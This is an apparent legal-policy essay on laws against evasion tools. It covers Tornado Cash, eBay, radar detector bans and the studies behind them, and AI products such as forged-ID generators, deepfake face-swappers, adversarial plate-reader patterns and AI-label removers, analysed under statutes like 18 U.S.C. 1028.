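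At a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked the prosecutor Ben Arad whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but suggested that merely maintaining it could be, because a mixer hides dirty money better when it also contains a lot of clean money. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* quotes her reply: "You were doing better before you started talking." Arad was right about how mixers work, but his argument would treat serving honest customers as evidence of a crime. The same argument would apply to a popular encrypted messaging app, because its honest users also give criminals more people to blend in with.

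Storm has pointed out that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees in 2022 by helping Tornado Cash users withdraw money privately. That makes it harder to argue that everyone who kept the mixer working was a criminal, though it doesn't excuse anything Storm did.

In late August 2026, with the acquittal motion still undecided, Failla moved Storm's retrial on the two deadlocked charges to April 26, 2027. Those charges carry a maximum sentence of 40 years, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm also faces up to five years on his existing conviction. His co-founder Alexey Pertsev is appealing a five-year Dutch sentence for money laundering.

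### eBay's listings and EZ Lynk's software

A marketplace is one step further from the offense than a manufacturer. In September 2023 the government sued eBay over products that other people had listed on its site. These included 343,011 parts for defeating vehicles' pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *EBay Beats Clean Air Suit Over Selling Polluting Car Parts* (2024). The Clean Air Act's ban also covers causing such a sale, so the government did not have to prove that eBay intended to help anyone pollute.

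Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed the case on September 30, 2024. She held that eBay was not the seller of other people's products and that its part in their transactions did not "cause" the sales. She also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. A site can lose this protection if it materially contributes to what makes the information unlawful, but Merchant found that eBay's help with listings was not a material contribution.

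The immunity mattered most for paint removers containing a restricted chemical. Judge Merchant agreed that the government had adequately alleged that eBay distributed them, but ruled that Section 230 still barred the claim, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. That result is open to criticism because the harm came from the chemical, and the government wanted to stop eBay from distributing it, whatever the listing said. But eBay could hardly stop the sales without checking and removing users' listings, which is the kind of burden Section 230 exists to prevent.

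The government appealed on November 26, 2024. After the change of administration, the Justice Department asked on April 24, 2025 to dismiss the appeal. The motion was unopposed, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Moves for Voluntary Dismissal of Its Appeal* (2025). Dropping the appeal left the ruling as one trial judge's view, which other judges need not follow.

The same appeals court soon considered a company much closer to the wrongdoing. EZ Lynk made a device and software that truck owners used to install "delete tunes", programs that disable pollution controls. The company claimed immunity under Section 230 because other people wrote the tunes. On August 20, 2025, the Second Circuit rejected that defense at the pleading stage. The government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the illegal software, according to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies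 Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025). The ruling revived the lawsuit but did not establish that the allegations were true.

It makes sense to treat eBay and EZ Lynk differently. eBay gave sellers of defeat devices the same listing tools it gave other sellers, while EZ Lynk allegedly helped actively to spread the illegal programs. Section 230 would not have helped Ramos or Storm, because it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

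### The conduct that hurts sellers most

Advertising is often the most damaging evidence because it shows what the seller wanted customers to do. It is strongest when it names the unlawful use, as in *Grokster*. Tornado Cash's promise of anonymity is more ambiguous because honest people also want privacy, so prosecutors needed Storm's conduct to show what he meant by it.

Customer support can be worse for a seller than advertising, because it connects the seller to a particular offender. Phantom Secure could remotely erase a customer's phone after the police had seized it, which helped the customer destroy evidence. By contrast, Cox kept pirates connected through the same routine service it gave everyone else, and the platforms in *Taamneh* gave ISIS no special help.

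A business that depends on unlawful use has a motive to encourage it. Grokster and its co-defendant gave their software away and earned money from advertisements, so their income grew as people used the programs more, and most of that use was infringing. The Court treated this as supporting evidence and said it would not have been enough alone. Cox charged its subscribers whether or not they pirated music, and the appeals court found that it had no direct financial benefit from the piracy. Storm's profits fall somewhere in between, because the founders made money from both criminals' and honest users' deposits.

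Refusing to act on known cases of misuse looks bad to a jury, but it is the weakest of these facts on its own. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement during the period in dispute, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Its employees wrote that they were unwilling to act on infringement notices and wanted to protect the company's revenue. The jury punished Cox heavily, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. In *Grokster*, the companies' failure to filter out pirated files counted against them only because there was other evidence that they wanted the piracy.

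Inaction is legally riskier for the seller when a statute makes knowledge part of the offense, as in the charge on which the jury convicted Storm. Such a law can discourage companies from investigating their customers, since what they find may be used against them. Criminal courts reduce that incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A seller who strongly suspects that a customer is moving stolen money can't avoid liability by choosing not to check.

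## Whether bans on evasion tools change behavior

Courts can punish people for owning or selling an evasion tool without knowing whether the punishment makes anyone safer. The safety argument for a ban depends on three claims: people who have the tool break the rule more than others, the tool causes them to do so, and a ban would reduce the harm. The research, most of it on radar detectors, supports the first claim well, does not settle the second, and offers little evidence for the third.

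### Do detectors make people speed?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied traffic at four rural interstate sites in Maryland, which allowed radar detectors, and Virginia, which banned them. The study, *Radar detector use and speeds in Maryland and Virginia* (Freedman, Williams and colleagues, 1990), found that vehicles with a detector in use were much more likely than others to be traveling at excessive speeds, in every category of vehicle. The Sixth Circuit reported the figures for tractor-trailers in *Radio Association on Defending Airwave Rights, Inc. v. Department of Transportation* (1995), a ruling on the federal ban on detectors in trucks: 35% of those with detectors were going faster than 65 mph, compared with 15% of those without, and 7% were going faster than 70 mph, compared with 2%.

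These differences are large, but they may exist only because drivers who already speed are more likely to buy detectors. Suppose that on a road with a 65 mph limit, 100 truckers always drive at 70 and another 100 always drive at 60. If 50 of the fast drivers and 20 of the slow ones buy detectors, 71% of owners will be speeding, compared with 38% of the others, even though the detectors haven't changed anyone's speed.

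Pezoldt and Brackett (1987) raised this possibility themselves in *The Influence of Radar Detectors on Texas Highway Traffic Speeds*. They sent two unmarked cars, about five miles apart, along 46 stretches of Texas highway. Both cars measured the speed of oncoming traffic with radar retuned to a frequency that detectors couldn't pick up, and the second also carried an ordinary police radar that set detectors off. Across 11,437 observations, trucks averaged 60.3 mph without the ordinary signal and 58.5 mph with it, and the share of trucks going above 70 mph fell from 2.3% to 0.5%. The average speed of cars hardly changed, but the share above 70 mph fell from 4.3% to 2.8%.

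The experiment shows that detectors slow some drivers down near radar. It can't show how fast those drivers would have gone on the rest of the road without a detector, which the second claim depends on. The same researchers repeated the test for NHTSA in Ohio, New York, Texas and New Mexico, and got broadly similar results. Pezoldt and Brackett (1988), in *The Impact of Radar Detectors on Highway Traffic Safety*, wrote that it was still "not known" whether drivers had chosen their higher speeds because of the detector. They believed detectors did some harm by undermining efforts to make drivers feel watched, but advised that the effect might be too small to justify the cost of studying it properly.

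They also looked for sudden braking, the hazard former Virginia trooper Charles Carrico described when he opposed repeal. They saw too few dangerous maneuvers to calculate a rate, and none led to a collision.

A convincing study would give detectors to some drivers at random and record everyone's speed for months, including on roads without police. Comparing Maryland with Virginia is a poor substitute, because the same trucks drive through both states.

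### How long drivers slow down

When researchers later exposed a whole stream of traffic to police radar, the share of vehicles going more than 10 mph over the limit fell from 42% to 28%, but it was back up to 38% a mile further on. Speeding vehicles with detectors slowed by about 15% at first and regained nearly half of the lost speed within that mile. A driver going 70 mph, for example, would have slowed to about 60 and then sped back up to around 64.

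Drivers with detectors slow down near police radar, but most of the benefit disappears almost as soon as they have passed it. This weakens the old sales claim that detectors make people more careful. The slowdown could still prevent a crash if police put their radar at a dangerous bend, but it does little at the next bend.

Detector manufacturers have promoted surveys in which owners report driving more miles between accidents than other people. The selection problem affects these surveys too, this time in the manufacturers' favor. People who buy detectors may do more of their driving on interstates, which have the lowest fatal crash rate of any major type of road, so they could have fewer accidents per mile even if they drove badly.

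When the federal government was considering the ban on detectors in trucks, RADAR, a trade association for makers, sellers and users of detectors, submitted a study by the Texas Research and Development Foundation. The foundation found no evidence that detectors were correlated with the number or severity of truck accidents, and it attributed most accidents to differences in speed between vehicles. But the government had little information about which crashed trucks had carried detectors, so the failure to find a correlation was weak evidence that detectors were harmless.

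### Kentucky's decoys

Drivers slow down whenever their radar detectors sound, so a highway department can try to slow traffic by setting the detectors off, without sending an officer. In the summer of 1986, Kentucky installed five unmanned radar transmitters on a steep, curving stretch of Interstate 75 south of Cincinnati that had an unusually high accident rate. It switched them off after about three months, when the FCC ruled that they broke its regulations. Congress then exempted that stretch of road for an experiment, and Kentucky turned the transmitters back on and added more.

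The most informative test in the Kentucky Transportation Research Program's *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (1988) compared drivers who had radar detectors with drivers who didn't. An observer beside the road noted which vehicles had visible detectors while a machine recorded their speeds. Among vehicles with detectors, 36.4% exceeded 65 mph when the radar transmitters were off, compared with 19.8% when the transmitters were on. Among vehicles without detectors, the share fell only from 28% to 27%. Both groups used the same lane of the same road, so the radar signal is the most likely explanation for the difference.

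At one site, about 900 fewer vehicles a day, roughly 3% of northbound traffic, exceeded the 55 mph limit by more than 15 mph. Average speeds fell by less than 2 mph. The researchers couldn't measure the effect on accidents, because Kentucky had begun diverting through-truck traffic around the area at about the same time, and construction would soon disrupt traffic for years.

*Temporal Speed Reduction Effects of Drone Radar in Work Zones* (1993) reports that a single transmitter failed to reduce speeds when drivers knew it was a decoy, a weakness that real police don't have. Two radar guns worked better because drivers couldn't be sure that both were fake. In most cases trucks slowed by 3 to 6 mph, but the effect on cars was unreliable. The Texas researchers hid 18 small transmitters along ten miles of road and found that trucks inside the signal area were almost 3 mph slower than trucks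 outside it. When they came back two days later for more measurements, all 18 transmitters were gone. They presumed that one or more detector users had taken them.

Decoy radar signals exploit a detector's inability to distinguish them from police radar. Drivers who believe every alarm slow down more often than they need to, while those who learn to ignore alarms can get caught by the police. Decoys work without a ban on detectors, and they would work less well if a ban succeeded, because fewer drivers would receive the signal.

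### The federal ban in trucks

In May 1988, safety organizations, police agencies and insurance representatives asked the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which then regulated trucking, to ban radar detectors in commercial vehicles. The agency refused that November because it considered speed enforcement a matter for the states.

Eight groups again requested a ban in July 1990. The Roanoke Times' *Groups Request Ban on Radar Detectors* (1990) reported that between 33% and 52% of the semitrailers checked in a seven-state survey were using detectors. The petitioners included the American Trucking Associations, whose president said the only reason to have a detector in a truck was "to drive faster than you ought to". Trucking companies had reason to support a ban, because they pay for the extra fuel that speeding uses and for many of the crashes. An association of independent drivers later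 opposed the ban in court.

The FHWA did not act on the petition until Congress ordered it to propose a rule, which it did in January 1992. The agency received 26,454 comments. Supporters included 442 police agencies and 24 state transportation and motor vehicle departments, while truckers and the detector industry objected. In April 1993 the agency told Congress that it could not establish a direct link between detectors and truck accidents, or a clear connection between existing bans and truck safety.

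That September, the Senate Appropriations Committee said it was "displeased" with the delay and told the FHWA to compare how common detectors were in trucks involved in speeding crashes and in trucks overall. The comparison would have shown whether detectors were linked to speeding crashes, but not whether they caused them, since reckless drivers may be more likely to buy detectors. The agency sent its rule to the White House budget office on October 8 without doing the study, and issued the ban in December.

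The rule forbids drivers to use or carry a radar detector in a commercial vehicle, and forbids companies to let them. The only exception is for a detector outside the driver's compartment that the driver can't reach, operate or perceive. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Detectors in Trucks, Buses Banned Under New Federal Rule* reported that drivers had until January 19 to get rid of their detectors and that states would set the penalties. The ban was still in force in July 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *Radar detectors* (2026).

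Because it had no direct evidence on accidents, the FHWA relied on a chain of six conditions:

1. Some truckers use detectors.
2. Those truckers drive faster than truckers without them.
3. Their accidents are more severe than those of trucks that aren't speeding.
4. The ban reduces the use of detectors.
5. Trucks then slow down.
6. Their accidents become less severe.

Traffic surveys gave good support to the first two conditions. The third and sixth are plausible because the energy in a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a truck has 16% more energy at 70 mph than at 65. The weak points are the fourth, which requires truckers to obey the ban, and the fifth, which assumes that they speed because they have detectors.

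The agency nevertheless estimated the ban's benefit in dollars. It started with the number of truck accidents in 1990 and estimated how many involved both speeding and a detector. It then assumed that the ban would make every injury in those accidents one level less severe on a standard scale and that a third of the deaths would become incapacitating injuries. It did not assume fewer accidents. The agency calculated a benefit of $68 million, which it said was 4.5 times the cost, implying a cost of about $15 million.

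The estimate assumes that the ban would make every speeding accident involving a detector less severe. If only half the truckers complied, the benefit would fall to $34 million. If half of those who complied kept speeding anyway, it would fall to $17 million, barely more than the cost, although some of the costs would fall too. The judges acknowledged that the FHWA had no evidence for its assumption that severity would drop by one level.

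In *Commercial Motor Vehicle Speed Control Devices* (1991), another federal agency, NHTSA, had recently advised against requiring speed limiters on trucks because it doubted that fast trucks were a large enough problem to justify them. The limiters might have been set at about 70 mph, and police had recorded a speed above 70 for only about 30 of the 4,063 tractor-trailers and similar trucks involved in fatal crashes each year. That figure understates what a detector ban might achieve, since police often can't establish a vehicle's speed and a truck doing 65 in a 55 mph zone is also speeding. But it makes a large benefit from a ban harder to believe.

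### Why the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban

RADAR and Frank Figuero, a trucker, asked the Sixth Circuit to strike down the rule. They first argued that the FHWA had to show that detectors cause accidents. Judge Milburn replied that Congress had told the agency to promote compliance with traffic laws as well as safe driving, and that the rule aimed to make accidents less severe, whether or not it prevented any.

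The challengers also said that a ban covering only trucks would make the roads more dangerous, because trucks would slow down while cars kept speeding around them. This was a reasonable concern, since some studies tied accidents to differences in speed more than to speed itself. But other studies contradicted them, and the court wouldn't require the agency to resolve the dispute. Milburn noticed that the argument also conflicted with the challengers' claim that detectors don't make truckers speed, since if that were true, banning detectors wouldn't slow the trucks.

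The court accepted the cost estimate because Congress had asked only for some kind of cost-benefit analysis and had recognized that the numbers might be hard to find. The agency didn't have to include the states' enforcement costs, because states could decide how far to enforce the ban. The court also found that Congress hadn't applied improper pressure. Congress had ordered only a proposal, and the Senate committee had expressed its displeasure without threatening the agency's budget. The agency had also finished its evaluation supporting the rule in August 1993, a month before the committee complained.

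The decision is sound administrative law, since judges reviewing a rule ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a plausible explanation. But it is poor evidence that the ban works, because the court let the FHWA act on a prediction, much as judges in Virginia and D.C. had let legislators do.

### Catching people who keep their detectors

The challengers' best practical argument was that existing bans didn't seem to keep detectors out of trucks. One insurance-institute study had found that trucks in Virginia, which banned detectors, were more likely to carry them than trucks in Maryland. The FHWA replied that truckers had little reason to remove a detector for a short trip through Virginia when most other states allowed them, and that a national ban would change this. It also cited a later study that found slightly less use in states with bans. Some police officers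 had similarly told the Texas researchers that they thought bans discouraged car drivers but had little or no effect on truckers, and that only a broad national ban could work.

Police can also find radar detectors electronically, by picking up stray signals from their oscillators. The first such receiver, or "detector detector", was the VG-2 Interceptor. Researchers drove a van with one of these receivers through 17 mostly midwestern and western states and found detectors in use in at least 52% of trucks. Among tractor-semitrailers, the share ranged from 39% in California to 69% in Oklahoma.

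Detector manufacturers responded by shielding the oscillator and changing its frequency. Police suppliers then made more sensitive receivers. The FHWA had predicted that detector manufacturers could make up for lost business by selling detector detectors to the police.

Demand from truckers did not disappear. In *Helping Truckers Break the Law*, Lockridge (2014) describes being invited by a major electronics company to see its new "stealth" detector at a truck show, two decades after the ban took effect. One product launch doesn't show how many truckers were still using detectors, but the company presumably expected some to buy it. Virginia's transportation department also bought decoy transmitters to slow traffic at roadworks by setting off drivers' detectors, even though the state bans detectors.

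### Publicized checkpoints

The evidence on drunk-driving checkpoints is better, because researchers have measured crashes and not only speeds. Tennessee held nearly 900 checkpoints in the year from April 1994 and publicized them heavily. Lacey, Jones and Smith, who evaluated the program for NHTSA, estimated that it reduced fatal crashes involving drunk drivers to about 20% below the number predicted from earlier trends. They found no similar fall in neighboring states, which makes a regional cause less likely. A 2014 review led by Gwen Bergen of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found a smaller typical reduction across American programs, about 9% in fatal crashes involving alcohol.

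These results suggest that publicized checkpoints deter drunk driving, as the police departments that announce them intend. The studies don't show what happens when an app reveals a checkpoint's exact street. Supporters of a ban on checkpoint apps therefore have good evidence that checkpoints save lives, but not that the apps lead to more deaths.

### When a higher fine backfires

A legislature that doesn't want to ban a tool could instead raise the fine for the underlying offense. But a higher fine also makes the tool more valuable, which can lead more people to buy it.

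Suppose a driver speeds 50 times a year, with a 10% chance of a fine each time. A detector costing $300 a year would cut that chance to 4%. If the fine is $75, the detector saves the driver $225 a year and isn't worth buying. If the state doubles the fine to $150, the detector saves $450 and the driver buys one. The expected penalty for each speeding trip is then $6, down from $7.50 before the increase. The driver's total yearly cost has risen from $375 to $600, so some people would give up speeding. But a driver who has already paid for the detector has less reason than before to slow down on any given trip.

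The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that avoidance weakens the traditional case for very high fines. A fine moves money from the driver to the state, but the $300 spent on a detector uses up real resources to hide an offense. The best fine may therefore be lower than the highest one offenders can pay. Jacob Nussim and Avraham Tabbach argued in *Deterrence and Avoidance* (2009) that tougher penalties can even increase offending when offenders can also choose how much to spend on avoidance.

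The law professor Chris Sanchirico pointed out in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that punishing people for avoiding detection gives them a reason to hide the avoidance too. Shielded radar detectors, for example, protect drivers from both speeding tickets and the police receivers used to enforce detector bans.

A tax on the tool avoids some of this. If the state taxes the detector at $200 a year, it costs $500 and saves only $450, so the driver in the example doesn't buy it and again faces an expected penalty of $15 per trip. A tax also lets people with a lawful use keep the tool if they value it enough. But the heaviest offenders will still buy the detector, since someone who speeds 100 times a year would save $900, more than the $500 cost. A tax therefore suits a tool with substantial lawful uses and modest harms. A ban is better when honest people hardly need the tool and one user can do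 serious damage, as with a device that turns traffic lights green.

The ban also has to be enforced well enough to deter drivers. If a driver in D.C. has a 5% chance each year of being caught with a detector, the maximum fine of $300 adds only $15 to the detector's expected yearly cost, far less than the $200 tax. A ban on sales can deter more by making detectors hard to find, but drivers in D.C. can buy one in neighboring Maryland.

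## AI products sold for evasion and the laws that reach them

A ban on sales is harder to enforce against software than against radar detectors, because a seller abroad can deliver software to anyone with a browser. By late 2026, people could get AI tools that forged identity documents, changed a face on live video, removed the labels from AI-generated content, or rewrote AI text so that detectors would miss it. Designers were also using AI to create printed patterns that interfere with license plate readers. A 1982 US law already covers the tools that forge identity documents. Several legislatures have since written rules that define AI tools by their purpose, only some of which concern evasion. The others, on cloned voices and sexual images, are relevant here for how they define a purpose-built tool.

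### OnlyFake

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges generally have to check who their customers are, and many accept a photo of a passport or driver's license. Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called OnlyFake that produced fake photos of these documents. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) reports that Nazarenko began by editing scans by hand, and a good one could take him a week. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI when it became widely available.

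A fake cost as little as $15. Customers could order a license from any of the fifty states, a US passport, a Social Security card, or a passport from any of about 56 other countries. They could choose whether the image looked like a scan or a snapshot of a card lying on a table. The site sold packages of up to 1,000 fakes.

OnlyFake told customers that they could use its products only "as a joke for friends". Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, which summarizes the indictment, reports that undercover FBI agents bought five documents in May and June 2024. A customer-service worker gave one of the agents tips on getting past the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The disclaimer is implausible for anyone buying 1,000 passports, and the worker's advice left it worth little, like the warning on Bryan Fleming's spyware site.

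Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in New York on February 26, 2026, to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*), the site produced at least 10,000 documents, and he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have earned only $150,000, so he probably sold many more, or kept cryptocurrency that rose in value.

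The charge carried up to 15 years in prison. In June a Manhattan federal judge sentenced Nazarenko to time served, a year in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. By then OnlyFake had imitators, and the FBI shut down some of them too.

Prosecutors did not need a law about AI because the charge concerns false documents, which are illegal whether the forger uses Photoshop or a neural network. Their announcement never mentions AI. The AI mattered commercially because it helped one person supply thousands of customers who had no skill at forgery.

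### Faces for identity checks

Many banks also ask a new customer for a selfie or a short video, which they compare with the photo on the identity document. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, warns in *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* that criminals can use AI-generated faces to get around these checks. A tool that fools a bank is an anti-enforcement tool, even though the bank isn't a police force, because the law requires the bank to look for people who are hiding their identity.

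Some sellers openly market AI products to criminals. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes Haotian AI, a program for scammers that replaces a person's face during a live video call. A reporter who tried it on Microsoft Teams saw his own face on another person's body. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, which quotes the investigation, says that Haotian has brought in more than $4 million and is probably built on free, open-source face-swapping tools. Its customers are therefore paying mostly for technical support. Closing Haotian would leave the free tools online but deprive less skilled scammers of the help they need to use them.

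Haotian's main purpose seems to be deceiving victims, and hiding the scammer from investigators is a useful side effect. The same is true of two sets of tools that Di Girolamo (2026) examined in *Deceptive by Design* for the research group C4ADS. The tools' makers advertised on Telegram, took cryptocurrency and offered features for hiding the user's identity. Di Girolamo concluded that these makers were likely targeting criminals. Taking cryptocurrency would be weak evidence alone, since honest businesses do it too, but all three practices together are stronger evidence.

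The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping programs collected from darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Most had no explicit feature for defeating identity checks, and only five could swap faces in real time. About 11 were presented as tools for entertainment, such as memes and live streaming. Four were for professional work such as visual effects, and two appeared to be for security testing.

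The reviewers relied on the programs' documentation and did not test the programs. Makers who want to avoid trouble have a reason to mention uses like memes and omit any mention of banks, so the count may understate how many programs were built for evasion. Even so, the reviewers searched places where fraudsters trade advice, and most of what they found was entertainment software. A ban on tools built to fool identity checks would probably cover businesses like Haotian's but miss most of the programs that fraudsters discuss.

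### Patterns that confuse plate readers

A plate reader uses software to find a license plate in a picture and turn it into text. The musician and engineer Benn Jordan used an AI model to generate patterns that disrupt this software. According to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S*, a person can still read a plate with such a pattern on it, but the software misreads the number or fails to detect the plate. A program sold to design these patterns for drivers would be purpose-built evasive AI, though the printed pattern itself is not.

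The most careful test so far is Kalidasu and Ganapathy's *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026). They printed a patterned border that surrounds a plate without covering any of it, and photographed a car from many distances and angles. The border cut correct readings by 49% overall and 60% in full sunlight. A second version, designed to make plate-reading software report a particular false number, succeeded about 14% of the time.

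These results apply to one car, one plate and one open-source reader whose inner workings the researchers could study. They did not claim that the border would work against commercial systems, and they withheld their software so that nobody could adapt it. In night photographs taken with a flash, the first version of the border increased correct readings by 35%, apparently because it helped the plate reader find the plate.

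Commercial AI coding assistants, which were not built for evasion, wrote all the project's code and suggested its two main technical ideas. A driver with the same aim would not need to buy an evasion product, although the researchers knew what to ask for and how to test the result.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that the border is legal in Texas. State law forbids coating or covering a plate and attaching stickers or emblems to it. Courts have held that a plate frame is not an emblem, but that it can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text. The border covers nothing. Their reading is plausible, since the law protects the plate's surface, but it is not a court ruling.

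Florida's newer law is broader. The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) defines the banned item by its purposes, which include "interfering with the ability to record" the plate's main features. A driver could argue that the camera records a clear picture and only the software misreads it. Prosecutors would have a stronger case under the ban on interfering with a plate's "detectability", but they would still have to persuade a judge that a sheet of printed paper is a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device". Florida's rule on coatings doesn't require a device and would probably be the easier charge.

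Other designers leave the plate alone. In August 2026 the security specialist Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a large supplier of plate readers. TechSpot reported that the camera still records such a car, but the pattern is meant to stop the software from recognizing it. Bitdefender explains that the plate stays uncovered because hiding it is illegal.

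Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern works, but he had not yet released the video. He told Fast Company Middle East that he was still looking for one pattern that works against many recognition models, since a pattern that beats one often fails against others. He had asked for $5,000 in crowdfunding and received more than $40,000.

He began the project so he could attend a protest without being tracked, which is a lawful aim. Police have also stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after Flock's cameras misread a plate. Witnesses and police officers can still read the plate on the Yaris and identify the car, so his project is a more defensible response to surveillance than a plate flipper.

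### Label removers and text rewriters

Many AI companies mark their systems' output with a visible logo or hidden data in the file. After OpenAI released its Sora 2 video generator in fall 2025, websites quickly began offering to erase the logo from its videos. These tools help people pass off fakes as real recordings, but they may also help a filmmaker who wants a clean picture and plans to disclose the AI in the credits. Most of the United States has no general rule against removing the logo. Federal copyright law forbids removing certain copyright information to hide infringement, but it does not specifically ban tools for doing so.

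Text rewriters, which sellers often call humanizers, rephrase AI-written text so that detection software will classify it as human. Whether they are anti-enforcement tools depends on whose rule the customer is breaking. A student who uses one to hide a chatbot's essay normally breaks a school's rule but no law. Other students who use one may have done nothing wrong. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Detectors have changed a lot since then, but someone who fears a false accusation still has an honest reason to want a rewriter.

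Public authorities check for AI text too. The US Justice Department uses a detector called Pangram, according to the podcast episode *I Spoke to an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). Some American judges require lawyers to disclose AI use in filings. A lawyer who runs a brief through a rewriter to avoid that duty is evading a court with the same product that the student bought.

A legislature can make it illegal to sell services that help students break a school's rules. England did this with essay-writing services in 2022, making it a crime to complete an assignment for a student commercially or to advertise the service. A student who uses such a service still faces punishment only from the school. The offense applies more clearly to a business that writes an essay than to one that rephrases text the student supplies, because a prosecutor would have to argue that rephrasing amounts to completing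 part of the assignment.

### The ban on document-making implements

Congress wrote a purpose test that suits AI forgery tools well, long before those tools existed. Section 1028 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, reproduced by govinfo, makes it a crime to produce, transfer or possess a "document-making implement" with the intent that someone will use it to make a false identification document. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The definition includes any template, computer file or software that is "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identification documents, real or false. Congress added software in 1998 and templates and computer files in 2000. The same definition appears on CustomsMobile, which checked the code for updates in November 2026.

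Putting an implement online where others can get it counts as transferring it, so a forger can't avoid the law by giving the software away.

Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.5 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly produced, transferred or possessed the implement and intended it to be used for forgery. This standard is stricter than the wiretap law's "reason to know". It protects a researcher who keeps a forgery program to train bank staff, even though the statute's only express exemption is for authorized investigators and similar officials. It might also help a seller who claims to care only about the money. OnlyFake's customer service shows how prosecutors could answer that claim.

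### A home computer in Rhode Island

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *United States v. Cabrera* (2000) is the most useful decision on how the definition treats general-purpose technology. In 1998 Vladimir Cabrera used an ordinary computer, scanner and printer, and Microsoft's photo program Picture It!, to forge driver's licenses, Social Security cards and immigration papers. He had scanned genuine documents and removed the personal details to make blank templates. A jury convicted him of possessing document-making implements, namely the computer, scanner and printer.

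Congress had already changed the definition by then, but the older wording applied to Cabrera. That wording covered implements "specially designed or primarily used" for making identification documents. His lawyer argued that nobody designs a home computer for forgery and that people mainly use computers for other things. A Secret Service agent admitted on the stand that computers have other uses.

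Judge Stahl held that the jury should look at Cabrera's own system, not at computers as a class. He also saw no principled way to choose the class, which could be all computers, all electronic devices, or only computers loaded with forged templates. Congress had meant to exclude office photocopiers from the law, according to a 1982 House committee report. Stahl accepted that an ordinary computer with no special software might be excluded for the same reason. He held that the law did cover Cabrera's computer, because Cabrera had turned it into a forgery system by adding the photo program and, above all, the templates.

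The court also held that "primarily used" refers to the defendant's own use. It noted that another appeals court had asked the same question about a man's mobile phone under a similar law, and had ruled in his favor because he mostly used the phone to make calls. There was no evidence that Cabrera used his equipment for anything except forgery. One of the three judges, Lynch, did not join this part of the opinion and would have used a different standard.

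American purpose tests therefore differ on whose use counts. Under the wiretap law in *Schweihs*, one burglar's use of an amplifier did not matter, while the drug paraphernalia law depends on how customers in general use a product. In the First Circuit, the forgery law, section 1028, depends on how the person on trial used the device. Because section 1028 also requires an intent to forge, someone who owns the same computer without that intent does not violate it.

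### Applying section 1028 to an AI model

Suppose a company publishes an image model that anyone can download. A programmer trains it further on images of driver's licenses until it produces convincing fakes, and a shop offers the adapted model through a web page, charging $10 a picture. A customer orders a license in a false name.

The company is probably safe from conviction. Like the office photocopier, its model was not configured for licenses, and the company does not intend for people to forge them. The programmer's version resembles Cabrera's computer after Cabrera added the templates. It is "specifically configured" for making identification documents, and if the programmer meant others to forge with it, posting it online is enough for a conviction. The shop possesses the implement and also makes and delivers false documents, which is the conduct Nazarenko admitted. The customer may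 commit a separate crime by using the license.

The law is harder to apply when a customer skips the shop and downloads the company's original model. If the customer runs it on a home computer and uses it only for forgery, *Cabrera* suggests that that copy becomes a document-making implement, while all other copies remain legal. If the customer instead uses a chatbot on the company's servers, the customer probably does not "possess" any implement, and prosecutors would have to rely on the false license itself.

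The law also has gaps. A false identification document must appear to come from a government or a similar public body, so the definition covers neither a face nor a forged utility bill, which some banks accept as proof of address. Section 1028 separately forbids using another person's "means of identification", including their biometric data, to commit certain crimes. That could apply to a fraudster who uses a real victim's face on video, but an AI-generated face may not belong to a real person. Prosecutors could still charge the user with fraud against the bank. The seller of a face-swapping program is harder to prosecute, since prosecutors would have to rely mainly on the general law on helping offenders.

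Another question is whether a picture that exists only on a screen is an identification document. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described Nazarenko's case as among the first over purely digital fakes. The statute mentions transferring documents "by electronic means", which supports the prosecutors, and the fakes were useful because banks treated them as documents. But Nazarenko pleaded guilty, so no judge had to rule on the question.

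### China's ban on tools for removing labels

China has the clearest rule against one kind of AI evasion tool. Its measures on labeling AI-generated content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require AI services to put a noticeable label on content that might mislead people and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for that metadata and warn users when a post is or may be AI-generated. Article 10 forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding these labels, or providing tools or services that help others do so.

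Labels on AI content are meant to let platforms and the authorities spot it, and a label remover defeats them much as a plate flipper defeats a toll camera. The rule against removing labels covers both the person who removes one and the business that supplies the tool, whether or not the tool uses AI.

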